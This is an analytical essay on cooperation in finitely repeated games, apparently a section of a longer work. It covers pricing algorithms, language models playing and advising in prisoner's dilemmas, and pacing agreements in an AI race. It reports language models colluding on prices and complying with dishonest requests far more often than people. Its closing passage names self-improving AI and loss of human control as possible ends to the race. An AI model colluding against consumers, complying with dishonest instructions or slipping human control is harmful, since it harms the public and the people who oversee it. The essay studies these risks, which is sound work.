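The DQN sellers and the experienced human players both cooperate for most of the game and defect near the end, a pattern that *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports for some language models. Both cooperate more when the game is longer, but they probably stop short of complete unraveling for different reasons.

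In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked participants to predict the other player's moves and found the predictions generally accurate. Participants also expected play to develop differently depending on whether the game had a known end. A person with accurate expectations may cooperate early because enough others will too. Each DQN seller faces a single rival rewarded only for profit, so it has no reason to delay undercutting in the hope that the rival will cooperate on principle. The sellers keep their prices high because they haven't learned that undercutting slightly earlier would be more profitable.

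More training of the same kind may not teach them this. When Friedrich and colleagues trained DQN sellers for longer with the seat limit, collusion stayed at the same level. Without the limit, collusion was still increasing when training ended. But the researchers describe how prices move within an episode only for fully trained programs, so the late price cuts could have started earlier as training went on, while prices in the rest of the episode rose. Averages hid the unraveling among human players in the same way.

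A better test would freeze one trained seller's strategy and let the other experiment until it found the best reply, then switch roles and repeat. If the frozen seller starts undercutting in period 18, the other's best reply should be to start in period 17 or earlier. A few dozen switches would probably bring prices down to the competitive level in every period. In ordinary training, both sellers change their strategies at the same time and experiment less and less, so neither may ever learn that undercutting earlier is more profitable.

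People therefore come closest to refuting the forecast that real agents will stop cooperating before a known end. The resilient cooperators knew which round was last, had hundreds of games to learn what that implied, and still didn't defect first, even though it cost them money. A program that maximizes profit would have started defecting first once it had learned that doing so earned more.

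## Language models as players and advisors

A pricing program may need thousands of games to learn that a late price cut is profitable, but a language model can read in its instructions that a game has ten rounds and work out the implications before its first move. Language models should therefore be among the agents most likely to behave as backward induction predicts. Firms and governments can also ask them for advice, so what the models recommend matters as well as how they play.

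### Ten rounds with a stated end

The broadest evidence comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which covers 25 models from seven developers. The prompts gave the total number of rounds, usually ten, and the number of the current round. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector got 5 points and a lone cooperator 0, while mutual cooperation paid 3 each and mutual defection 1 each. The table shows how often five of the models cooperated, averaged over all opponents and several kinds of cooperation game:

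| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated as often in the last round as in the round before. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never cooperated after that. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round of such games.

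Opus 4.6 played against simple programs, some of which defected from the start, so its 57 percent doesn't mean that it betrayed cooperative partners 43 percent of the time. Over all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and less than 5 percent of the time after its opponent had defected. The change in cooperation from round nine to round ten is therefore a better measure of how a model responds to the end of the game than the level in round ten, and Opus 4.6's cooperation rate stayed almost the same.

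In its written reasoning, Opus 4.6 mentioned fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. Its training may have given it a preference for cooperation for its own sake, but the study acknowledges that the model may just not have applied backward induction. Better reasoning would end the cooperation in the second case but not in the first.

Gemini 3 Pro clearly responded to the last round, but it didn't apply the same reasoning to earlier rounds, since it cooperated as often in round nine as in round eight. GPT-5 Nano played as backward induction prescribes. However, a model that defects in every game would play the same way, and the study included no open-ended games for comparison.

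The study has limited evidence on its most capable models, which played each fixed program only once per game and never played each other. In one of the games, players share a resource that collapses if they take too much. Holding back in that game can be in a player's own interest even in the last round, so some of the late cooperation may be consistent with backward induction.

*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner but smaller experiment, in which the models played each other in a prisoner's dilemma of exactly ten rounds. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and in no earlier round. The other four models, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, cooperated in all ten rounds. They did so even though, as Pal and colleagues point out, defecting in the last round earns more whatever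 a player believes about the other, which a player can work out without backward induction.

A model might also respond to the word "finite" without working out what it implies. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for this in a public goods game. Four players received 20 tokens each round and chose how many to put into a common pool. Each token in the pool paid every player 0.4 tokens, so for each token contributed, the contributor lost 0.6 and the other three gained 1.2 in total. When people played this game for ten rounds, their average contribution fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models, all from the Qwen 2.5 family, mostly kept their contributions level or raised them slightly.

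The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt described an indefinite game instead of a finite one. But when the prompt pointed out the final round, the model still contributed its usual amount in all but one of the settings tested. Teo concludes that the model retrieves a response that suits the type of game rather than computing one from its position in the game. This may well be true of small models, but it does not fit Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5, which changed their play in exactly the right round.

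Experiments of this kind are easy to get wrong. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier paper, in which models had kept cooperating through all 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The earlier paper compared this with the backward-induction prediction for a game with a known end, but the prompts had shown only the current round number, so the models could not know that round 15 was the last. The corrected cooperation rates, 89 to 95 percent, are what one might expect from cooperative players in an open-ended game. The audit also found that a limit on answer length had made some models return nothing, and the software had recorded these blanks as moves.

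Even sound results go out of date quickly, because cooperation rates can change sharply between versions. Across all opponents and cooperation games in the 25-model study, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50 percent of the time and the later GPT-5 Nano 1.5 percent. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 percent for Gemini 3. Developers have since released newer models than any of these. The results are good evidence that capable models can respond to a known end of the game in very different ways, but they don't reliably predict how the next model will behave.

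### Games with no fixed end

When no round is known to be the last, thinking ahead can favor cooperation. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models setting prices in open-ended markets colluded, as the Q-learning programs had. So reasoning from a description of the game doesn't by itself lead an agent to defect.

A more demanding test is whether models cooperate less when the future matters less. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gave six models Dal Bó's experiment, which matches games of fixed length with games of random length. Like people, the models cooperated more when they could expect further rounds, but they applied this rule more rigidly than people do and responded less to changes in the game.

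Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the horizon much more. They ran tournaments in which two language models played the prisoner's dilemma against each other and ten standard strategies, including grim trigger and tit-for-tat. The prompt told the models to maximize their total score and gave the chance that the game would end after each round. They cooperated at these rates:

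| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the continuation probability is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. The first two tournaments were above this threshold, at 0.90 and 0.75, and the third was well below it, at 0.25. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in the first two and defected in the third, roughly in line with theory. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more in the third tournament, where grim trigger could not sustain cooperation.

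Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well received more copies in the next phase. When the chance of ending was 75 percent, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini disappeared by the third phase. If firms chose their software by its results in such an environment, the cooperative model wouldn't last. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the rates depend partly on which opponents survived, so small differences in the table mean little. The drop from 77 to 2 percent is too large to explain this way.

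Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximize their own points in four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. On a scale from 0 percent (the payoff from universal defection) to 100 percent (the payoff from full cooperation), the models averaged 7 percent in single games and 59 percent when the same players met repeatedly with a continuation probability of 0.8. Most of the reasons the models gave concerned their own points and their opponents' likely strategies, so they were cooperating largely out of self-interest.

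Repetition did much less to sustain cooperation when partners changed after every round. Average cooperation was only 32 percent when the models could see how their current partner had behaved in recent rounds with others, and it fell to 23 percent when they could also see how those other players had behaved before. The added information should help a player tell an unprovoked defection from a punishment, but the models seemed unable to use it. They even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet.

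Changing the continuation probability from 0.7 to 0.9 made almost no difference to repeated play with the same partner. This is weak evidence of a failure to respond to the horizon, because all the values tested favored cooperation. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, grim trigger can sustain cooperation from a continuation probability of 0.5, and even the stricter standard that allows for a partner who may always defect requires only about 0.67. A player who checked only whether cooperation could be worthwhile would therefore behave the same way at 0.7 and 0.9. The tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros are a better test because they included values on both sides of the threshold.

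Tewolde and colleagues found that in single games, recent models defected whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. Earlier studies they cite found that models trained to reason at length were less cooperative than others and more inclined to free-ride. Reasoning may have contributed to the decline in cooperation, but a model can defect without it.

### From playing to advising

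All these experiments tested models as players. An advisor only recommends a move, and its principal decides whether to follow it. The principal also sets the advisor's goal, which can matter more than the horizon.

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the other player 2. An advisor that counts only its principal's points should recommend defecting in a known last round. If the principal also cares about the rival's points, and values each at more than half of one of its own, the advisor should recommend cooperating in every round, including the last. If the principal wants to finish ahead of the rival, the advisor should recommend defecting in every round, however long the game lasts. Each act of cooperation reduces the principal's lead by 3 points, and the prospect of future mutual cooperation can't make up for that because mutual cooperation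 leaves the lead unchanged.

Pal and colleagues tested how models respond to such instructions by adding single sentences to a neutral description of an open-ended game. The description already stated that the final reward was the player's total points. Without an added sentence, all five models usually cooperated in the first round and always cooperated after mutual cooperation. Adding "Try to get more points than the other agent" made every model except Llama 3.3 always defect, which is the right response to that instruction. But "Maximize your own number of points" also made Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defect almost constantly, even though that is a poor way to maximize points against a rival who reciprocates.

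It is unclear why models with the same instruction cooperated so much more in the repeated games of Tewolde and colleagues. Most of those models were newer and wrote out their reasoning, while Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter. Neither difference fully explains the gap, because GPT-4o took part in both experiments and earned about half of the cooperative gain in the repeated games, and Gemini 3 Flash did as well without written reasoning as with it. Tewolde and colleagues also stated the continuation probability, which may have made the future harder to overlook. A government that asked an AI system to maximize the national interest might therefore get different advice depending on how fully the government described the future.

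Human advisors and negotiators sometimes refuse instructions they find dishonest. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* cites research by Köbis and colleagues in which language models complied with dishonest requests 79 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for people. That research concerned agents who act on someone's behalf, and an advisor may respond differently, but it suggests that replacing people with AI systems could remove some of the reluctance that now keeps agreements in place.

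The best recommendation also depends on what the rival's advisor will recommend. Suppose that the game has ten rounds and that the rival follows its own advisor, which stops cooperating for good if the principal defects. That advisor might cooperate to the end with a cooperative partner, as Claude Opus 4.6 mostly did. It might defect in the last round, like Gemini 3 Pro, or always defect, like GPT-5 Nano. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the principal's total would be:

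| The principal's plan | Rival cooperates unless betrayed | Rival defects in round ten | Rival always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defect first | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| Defect in round ten | 21 | 19 | 9 |
| Defect from round nine | 20 | 20 | 9 |
| Defect from round one | 12 | 12 | 10 |

Defecting from round one earns 8 points fewer than defecting from round nine if the rival is willing to cooperate, and only 1 point more if the rival always defects. It is the best plan only if the chance that the rival always defects is above 8/9, or about 89 percent. An advisor that is unsure about the rival should therefore seldom recommend defecting at once. The choice between defecting in round nine and waiting until round ten depends on which kind of cooperative rival is more likely.

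A principal who cares only about points does best by defecting in round ten, whatever they believe about the rival. A strong advisor with this objective should therefore recommend a late defection, and an advisor on the other side can anticipate that. If each advisor is certain that the other reasons the same way, backward induction leads both to recommend defecting from the start. Doubt about the other side can prevent this, as in the model by Kreps and colleagues.

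### The same advisor on both sides

Rival firms or states might consult the same language model. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, discuss the related case of an AI system that plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The copy will probably make the same choice as the system, and mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, so it seems that the system should cooperate.

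Philosophers disagree about this argument. Evidential decision theorists accept it, because they judge a choice by the outcome one should expect on learning that one had made it. Causal decision theorists consider only what the choice brings about, so they recommend defecting, since one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

On the evidential view, the two don't have to be perfect copies. Let *r* be the probability that they make the same choice. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating has an expected value of 2*r*, and defecting has an expected value of *r* + 3(1 − *r*), or 3 − 2*r*. Cooperating is at least as good when 2*r* ≥ 3 − 2*r*, and so

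*r* ≥ 3/4.

Two principals who use the same model may not reach this level. They will describe their situations differently and give the model different goals. Pal and colleagues found that adding one sentence could make a cooperative model defect almost always. Rivals with unequal patience or information would differ even more.

Advising raises another problem, because each principal can ignore the advice. Suppose the shared model recommends cooperation to both sides in a single round, and both know this. Each principal can then expect the other to cooperate, and would gain a point by defecting. If both reason this way, both defect, even if the model had excellent reasons for its advice. Two copies that make the moves themselves don't have this problem.

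Sharing an advisor could even help cooperation unravel, by removing some of the doubt that sustains it. A principal with access to the rival's advisor can ask what it would recommend in the rival's position. If it would recommend defecting in round ten, the principal can plan to defect in round nine, and the rival can ask the same question. Some doubt would remain, because neither side knows whether the other will follow the advice or what instructions it gave, but less than between two human negotiators who keep their thinking to themselves.

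Cooperation is more secure if the principals commit to programs that can read each other's code. The simplest program Conitzer and Oesterheld describe cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both principals submit this program, neither can gain by submitting a different one, because any change to the code makes the other's program defect. This also makes the arrangement fragile, because even a harmless difference in the code would end cooperation.

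A more robust program cooperates outright 1 percent of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright. Every program in the chain then copies that move, so the two always cooperate, even if their code differs in other ways. A rival who submitted a program that always defects would get 3 points 1 percent of the time and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1.02 points, compared with 2 from cooperating.

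These programs work in a single round, so they would also work in a known last round. They avoid backward induction because the response to a defection comes within the same round. But each side must be able to verify the other's code and be sure that nobody will replace or overrule it. A principal who only asks a model for advice gives the rival no such assurance.

### Whether smarter advisors make collective action easier

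Suppose several neighboring states are in an arms race, and each has an AI diplomat that represents it faithfully and is much more capable than any human negotiator. The diplomats might end the race by finding an agreement that people had missed, or they might find better ways to outmaneuver each other. People who worry about humanity gradually losing control to AI disagree about which is more likely, and so about whether giving everyone a loyal AI representative would solve the problem.

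The best evidence for the hopeful answer comes from two further arrangements that Tewolde and colleagues tested, both in games played only once. In one, players could hand their move to a mediator, a program whose plan everyone could see in advance. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the rival delegates, a player gets 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out. If the rival stays out, delegating has the same result as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, so cooperation doesn't require a later round.

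The other arrangement was a contract that required payments between the players. Suppose anyone who defects must pay the other player 2 points. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 points but leaves only 1 after the payment, less than the 2 from cooperating. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 2 points through the payment, while defecting too earns 1.

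The models had to design these mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which one to use. They reached 70 percent of the cooperative gain with mediators and 80 percent with contracts, compared with 7 percent in the unmodified games. Better models benefited more. With mediators, Gemini 3 Flash earned 87 percent of the gain when it reasoned before answering, while GPT-4o earned 24 percent. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, so a single capable advisor might help several weaker ones.

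Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Mediators, contracts and repeated play with the same partner rewarded cooperation, and under each of them the average rose to 99 or 100 percent of the cooperative gain. In the unmodified single games, which did not reward cooperation, the average fell from 7 to 2 percent.

On a pessimistic view, intelligence helps each side exploit existing incentives. Capable diplomats might compete to commit themselves first, so that the others have to give way. States with weaker diplomats might reject a complicated power-sharing agreement, fearing it would eventually leave them powerless. Giving everyone a better advisor doesn't remove these problems, and unequal advisors could make them worse.

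Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which nearly shared goals are not enough either. Two AI agents each choose a quality from 0 to 7 for their part of a service, and the whole service is only as good as the worse part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus 4 points if its own part has the lower quality or 2 points if the two are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9. If one then drops to 6, it gets 10, so each has a reason to undercut the other. The same reasoning applies at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 2 points each. Agents that reasoned less carefully might have stayed at 7. With enough quality levels, the equilibrium is the same even if the bonus for being lower is tiny compared with the value of good service.

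CoopEval favors the hopeful answer when players can make binding arrangements. But its software guaranteed that the mediator would follow its published plan and that every payment would go through. Rival states have no such guarantee, and an advisor that can draft a good treaty may also notice when its principal could profit by breaking it.

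## Stability, stakes and symmetry in an AI race

When nobody can enforce an agreement, rivals have to rely on the prospect that a breach today will lose them cooperation later. Collusion between the pricing programs also depended on this prospect, but in a very favorable setting. The same two sellers met in the same market for hundreds of thousands of periods, a single price cut gained them little, and both used the same program with the same information. Companies or governments that agreed to pace AI development would only partly have these advantages. Several experiments have removed the advantages one at a time, which gives some idea of how much each matters.

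### The same market and the same rival

A program can learn that undercutting is unprofitable only if undercutting keeps leading to similar results. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, made this harder by letting demand switch at random between a low and a high level. Two Q-learning programs sold an identical product that cost nothing to make, and customers bought from the cheaper seller. Both programs observed the level of demand before setting their prices. The joint monopoly price was 3 when demand was low and 5 when it was high.

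With a discount factor of 0.96, the programs learned to charge more when demand was high in about four fifths of sessions. In those sessions they earned 72 percent of the monopoly profit, compared with 85 percent when Ye trained them with fixed demand. Most of the difference came from periods when the two programs chose different prices and one lost all its customers.

So learned cooperation can survive a changing market, at least if everyone can see the changes and the same two situations recur. It is less clear that punishment sustained it. The programs learned the same pattern just as often when Ye removed their memory of past prices, and about half of the most tempting price cuts would have been profitable.

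A new rival disrupts collusion much more, as it did when Calvano and colleagues rematched their programs. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained many pairs of Q-learning programs separately and then matched programs from different pairs. The profit gain was between 70 and 87 percent during training, depending on the sellers' costs, but fell to about zero against an unfamiliar opponent, even though costs and demand were the same. Even programs whose pairs had settled on the same high price could react so differently to price cuts that they never returned to that price together.

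When Eschenbaum and colleagues let the programs keep learning, collusion returned, but too slowly to be practical in a real market. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, put recovery in such studies at roughly 40,000 rounds, or more than a year if prices change every 15 minutes.

In some markets, collusion survived a change of opponent when the programs could see only their own last price. Such programs can't punish undercutting, so this result supports the idea that simple pricing rules carry over to new opponents more than the idea that cooperation does.

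Luo and colleagues studied how firms would set up their programs if they knew they would face an unfamiliar rival. Each firm picked a type of pretrained program, such as one that colludes readily or one that also resists exploitation, and decided how fast the program should keep learning. The researchers then looked for choices that neither firm would want to change. When the firms had equal costs, these choices led to about 50 to 70 percent of full collusion after 10,000 rounds, or roughly three months. Collusion was weaker over 3,000 rounds and when the programs started with pessimistic estimates of future profit, which the researchers compare to a belief that the rival is unlikely to cooperate.

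Language models needed far fewer rounds. In the same study, GPT-5 mini played 50 rounds with four possible prices. Without any record of earlier games, it mostly charged the competitive price. Some versions had a record of games against an opponent that returned cooperation, and two of these came close to full collusion with each other. One could restore cooperation after a long run of low prices by persistently trying high ones. By contrast, the full version of *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* reports that most pairs of unfamiliar Q-learning programs earned less than the competitive profit over their first 100 rounds if they didn't adapt.

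An AI race would offer very few rounds. If developers decided twice a year whether to keep to a pacing agreement, they would make only 20 decisions in ten years. The systems would also be much more capable each time, so earlier results would be a poor guide to the consequences of a breach. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) also argues that AI systems change the environment they enter, because people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to them. The more a system exploits past patterns, the sooner others adapt and make those patterns obsolete. Learning by trial and error seems hopeless under these conditions.

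The other half of the condition, that the rival is familiar, holds better. The United States and China can't switch to new partners, and they have long dealt with each other over trade and weapons. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also competed for years. People and language models can both draw on a record like this, although a hostile record may lead them to expect betrayal. If rivals relied on AI advisors and replaced them every few months, each replacement might act like a new opponent, though a language model could at least read the record its predecessor left.

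### What a single breach can gain

In the simplified two-price market described earlier, a seller that undercuts its rival gains only about a quarter of what it loses in each later period of competition. Undercutting is more tempting with four sellers, because there are more customers to take. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) calculates that if three sellers charge the monopoly price of 2.05 and the fourth drops to 1.50, the fourth seller's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34. Under competition, each seller earns 0.08. Grim trigger can deter this price cut if the discount factor is at least 0.54, which is still far below the 0.95 that most of these experiments use.

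Sellers in these experiments can also afford mistakes, because none of them goes bankrupt or loses its customers for good.

Ye's market shows how learners respond when the temptation varies. At the monopoly price, a seller that slightly undercuts its rival gains 4.5 when demand is low and 12.5 when it is high. A price war costs each seller an average of 8.5 in every later period in both cases, because the next period's demand doesn't depend on the present one. Deterring an undercut when demand is high therefore requires a discount factor of at least

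12.5/(12.5 + 8.5) ≈ 0.60.

At a discount factor of 0.66, grim trigger could sustain the monopoly price at both levels of demand, but the programs did much worse. The most common result was an average price of 1.44 when demand was low and 0.77 when it was high, so cooperation was weaker when cheating would have been more profitable.

In an AI race, the gain from a breach could be much larger than anything in these markets. Suppose that defecting against a cooperator brings 10 points instead of 3, and that the other payoffs stay at 2, 1 and 0. Cooperating forever is still worth 2/(1 − *p*), while defecting is now worth 10 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good when 2 ≥ 10 − 9*p*, and so

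*p* ≥ (10 − 2)/(10 − 1) = 8/9.

The threshold was 1/2 when defecting brought 3 points. Defecting now gains a player 8 points over cooperating and still costs 1 point in each later round, so cooperation holds only if the players expect at least eight more rounds on average, instead of one. The stricter standard, which allows for a partner who may always defect, rises from 2/3 to 9/10. With these payoffs the players would do even better by taking turns defecting, which averages 5 points a round, but rivals in a race can hardly take turns winning.

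A lasting lead could be worse for cooperation than a large one-time gain, because it weakens the punishment. Suppose that a breach brings only 3 points at first, but that the leader then gets *d* points in every later round instead of 1. Grim trigger works if

*p* ≥ 1/(3 − *d*).

The threshold is 1/2 when *d* is 1 and 2/3 when *d* is 1.5. When *d* reaches 2, the leader does as well after the breach as under cooperation, so no continuation probability below 1 is high enough to sustain cooperation.

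There is some evidence that leads in AI don't last. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and about four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model anybody could download that did about as well on many tests. If rivals can catch up this quickly, a breach gives one side a few months' advantage, and the other side can still respond. But past leads are weak evidence about a lead in systems that can speed up AI research.

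Rivals can also reduce the stakes. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a simple market, sellers need more patience to sustain a higher price, because each has more to gain by undercutting it. By the same reasoning, a modest pacing agreement should be easier to keep than an ambitious one, and one with small steps and frequent checks should be easier to keep than one that lets a cheater get far ahead before anybody notices.

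Growing stakes can help sustain cooperation for a while. If every payoff in the standard game grew by 20 percent a round, the grim trigger threshold would fall from 1/2 to about 0.42, because a player who defected today would give up larger gains later. Cooperation is in danger when the present round matters more than the rounds likely to follow.

### Unequal sellers

Keppo and colleagues tested what happens when sellers differ, using language models in the market of Calvano and colleagues. Their main model was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The prompt gave each seller its cost and a discount factor but not the demand formula, and in most of the experiments sellers could see up to 100 rounds of past prices. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. The table gives averages over ten runs:

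| Sellers | Price | Above $1.47 | Rounds until prices converged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two sellers who ignore the future | $1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient seller, one who ignores the future | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Only one seller sees the other's past prices | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| A large model and a smaller one | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| A language model and a fixed Q-learning program | $1.51 | 2% | did not converge |
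| A language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% | did not converge |
| Three patient sellers | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient sellers | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient sellers | $1.51 | 3% | did not converge |

Unequal patience cut the price increase by more than half. In theory it should have eliminated the increase, because grim trigger works only if both sellers are patient enough, and a seller with a discount factor of 0 has no reason to avoid undercutting. The patient seller nevertheless kept its price at about $1.65 in a typical run, and the other charged slightly less.

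The smaller model had 14 billion parameters. In a typical run the larger model set a fairly steady price, the smaller one gradually adopted it, and the larger one then undercut the smaller one slightly. Prices took more than twice as long to converge as with two equal models but ended up almost as high.

The results for three or more sellers need correcting because the competitive price in this market is $1.47 only with two sellers and falls as more enter. Lee gives $1.33 for four sellers with the same demand formula, which also implies about $1.37 for three and $1.31 for five. Three sellers therefore charged 46 percent more than the competitive price, four charged 23 percent more and five charged 15 percent more. Three sellers reached the monopoly price, perhaps because $2.00 is a round number that was easy to agree on. Cooperation was still harder with more sellers, but the 3 percent figure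 understates how far five sellers were from competition.

Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5 mini, with five runs per condition. Two patient sellers priced 57 percent above the competitive level, compared with 36 percent when their patience differed and 42 percent when their data differed. The researchers read this as confirmation that inequality weakens collusion. However, the two patient sellers charged $2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price of about $1.92. This drove away so many customers that each seller would have earned only about 0.24, close to the competitive profit of 0.22. Sellers with unequal patience charged $2.00, at which each would have earned about 0.33. Inequality therefore probably raised the sellers' profits with this model, even though it lowered prices.

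### Mixed models

Lee tested another kind of inequality in four-seller markets, using 11 combinations of inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time. In markets with only one model, the profit gain was 79 percent for Claude, 72 percent for Gemini, 24 percent for DeepSeek and −15 percent for GPT, whose prices often drifted far above the monopoly level.

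Mixing models made little difference by itself. The average profit gain was 31 percent in mixed markets and 40 percent in single-model markets, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 92 percent, more than either model reached alone. Only the market with all four models was clearly less collusive, at 2 percent. A single unstable model could also keep prices from settling. Prices settled in only 11 of 100 runs with GPT, compared with 102 of 120 runs without it.

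This qualifies Keppo and colleagues' finding that a Q-learning program and a language model fail to collude. Differences between sellers seem to matter less than whether one seller's behavior keeps the others from settling on a strategy.

The models also did little to defend the high prices. After the first 30 periods, Gemini lowered its own price in the period after a new undercut only 22 percent of the time, and Claude did so 18 percent of the time. Gemini tended to raise prices in mixed markets but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when paired with them, because they charged slightly less and it didn't cut its price in response. A developer that slowed down first and didn't respond when others kept going might do as badly.

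### Developers and states compared with sellers

The conditions of an AI race differ from those of a standard pricing experiment in several ways:

| | Pricing experiments | Leading developers | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resources** | Equal costs | Several can afford very large training runs | US export controls limit China's access to advanced chips |
| **Hidden capabilities** | None | Companies test models internally before release | Each side knows more about its own companies' models |
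| **Number of rivals** | Usually two | At least five or six | Two governments, each with several companies |
| **Seeing a breach** | Exact prices, one period later | Releases are public, but most training is not | Satellites can find data centers but not see what runs in them |

Unequal costs are a better comparison than model size for a gap in computing power, because more computing power would change what a developer can gain by racing. The larger and smaller models in Keppo and colleagues' study had the same costs and customers, and differed only in how well they chose prices. The small effect of model size therefore does not show that a gap in computing power would do little harm. When Luo and colleagues gave one seller a cost of 1 and the other a cost of 0.8, collusion no longer persisted, and the seller with the lower cost did best with a program that competed. Calvano and colleagues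 had found high profits with unequal costs, but they had assigned both sellers the same program.

This suggests that the United States, with its advantage in chips, has less reason than China to accept a pacing agreement. The condition holds better among the richest American developers, whose resources are more alike.

Hidden models make it harder to detect a breach, and Keppo and colleagues derive how much this matters. Let *ρ* be the probability that the other side detects a breach. A breach is then punished only with probability *ρ*, so with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 the grim trigger threshold becomes

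*p* ≥ 1/(1 + *ρ*).

If defecting against a cooperator brings 10 points, the threshold is 8/(8 + *ρ*). The table also gives the number of further rounds that the players must expect on average:

| Chance of detection | Defecting brings 3 | Defecting brings 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 (1 round) | 0.89 (8 rounds) |
| 50% | 0.67 (2 rounds) | 0.94 (16 rounds) |
| 10% | 0.91 (10 rounds) | 0.99 (80 rounds) |

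Large stakes and poor detection multiply each other's effect. With 20 decisions in ten years, rivals could meet the requirement of 16 rounds for a while, but they could never meet the requirement of 80.

Unequal information doesn't always end cooperation. Ye also ran a version in which only one seller could see the level of demand. At a discount factor of 0.66, every session ended at the competitive price. At 0.96, the uninformed seller usually kept one price throughout, and the informed seller earned about 11 percent more. A patient side may therefore tolerate some disadvantage. Neither this experiment nor Keppo and colleagues' covers the case where both sides hide something, which is more likely in an AI race.

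Developers keep unreleased models secret, but they can still learn about each other by testing released models and from employees who move between companies. The largest training runs also need buildings, electricity and chips that are hard to hide. A better algorithm or a model used only internally leaves much less evidence, so a rival may learn of it only after the developer has gained a lead.

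Two governments might cooperate more easily than a larger group, since two or three sellers colluded far more easily than five. But each government would have to control all its leading companies, and would have trouble inspecting the other's. An agreement among companies in one country would involve more parties, but a single regulator could inspect them all. If that raised the chance of detecting a breach from 10 to 50 percent, the companies would need to expect only a fifth as many further rounds to keep cooperating, whatever the stakes.

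## Whether an AI race has a visible end

These thresholds assume that the chance of another round stays the same. In an AI race it may fall as the systems improve, and rivals who expect this may stop cooperating long before the race is over. A round counts as the last one if rivals cannot later reward or punish what happened in it. The game can therefore end while all the companies and governments still exist.

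### Where the race might end

One possible end to an AI race is a lead so large that the other sides can no longer retaliate. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that artificial general intelligence would give the winner an almost permanent monopoly. Nuclear deterrence would then stop working, and each side would have a reason to launch an unsafe system to get there first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a race between the United States and China and finds that "wonder weapons" from an AI breakthrough would make the race less stable.

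Self-improving AI could produce such a lead. Once AI systems do AI research better than people, each system can help build the next, and a lead of a few months might grow instead of fading. Loss of human control would end the race differently, because people on both sides would no longer make the important decisions.

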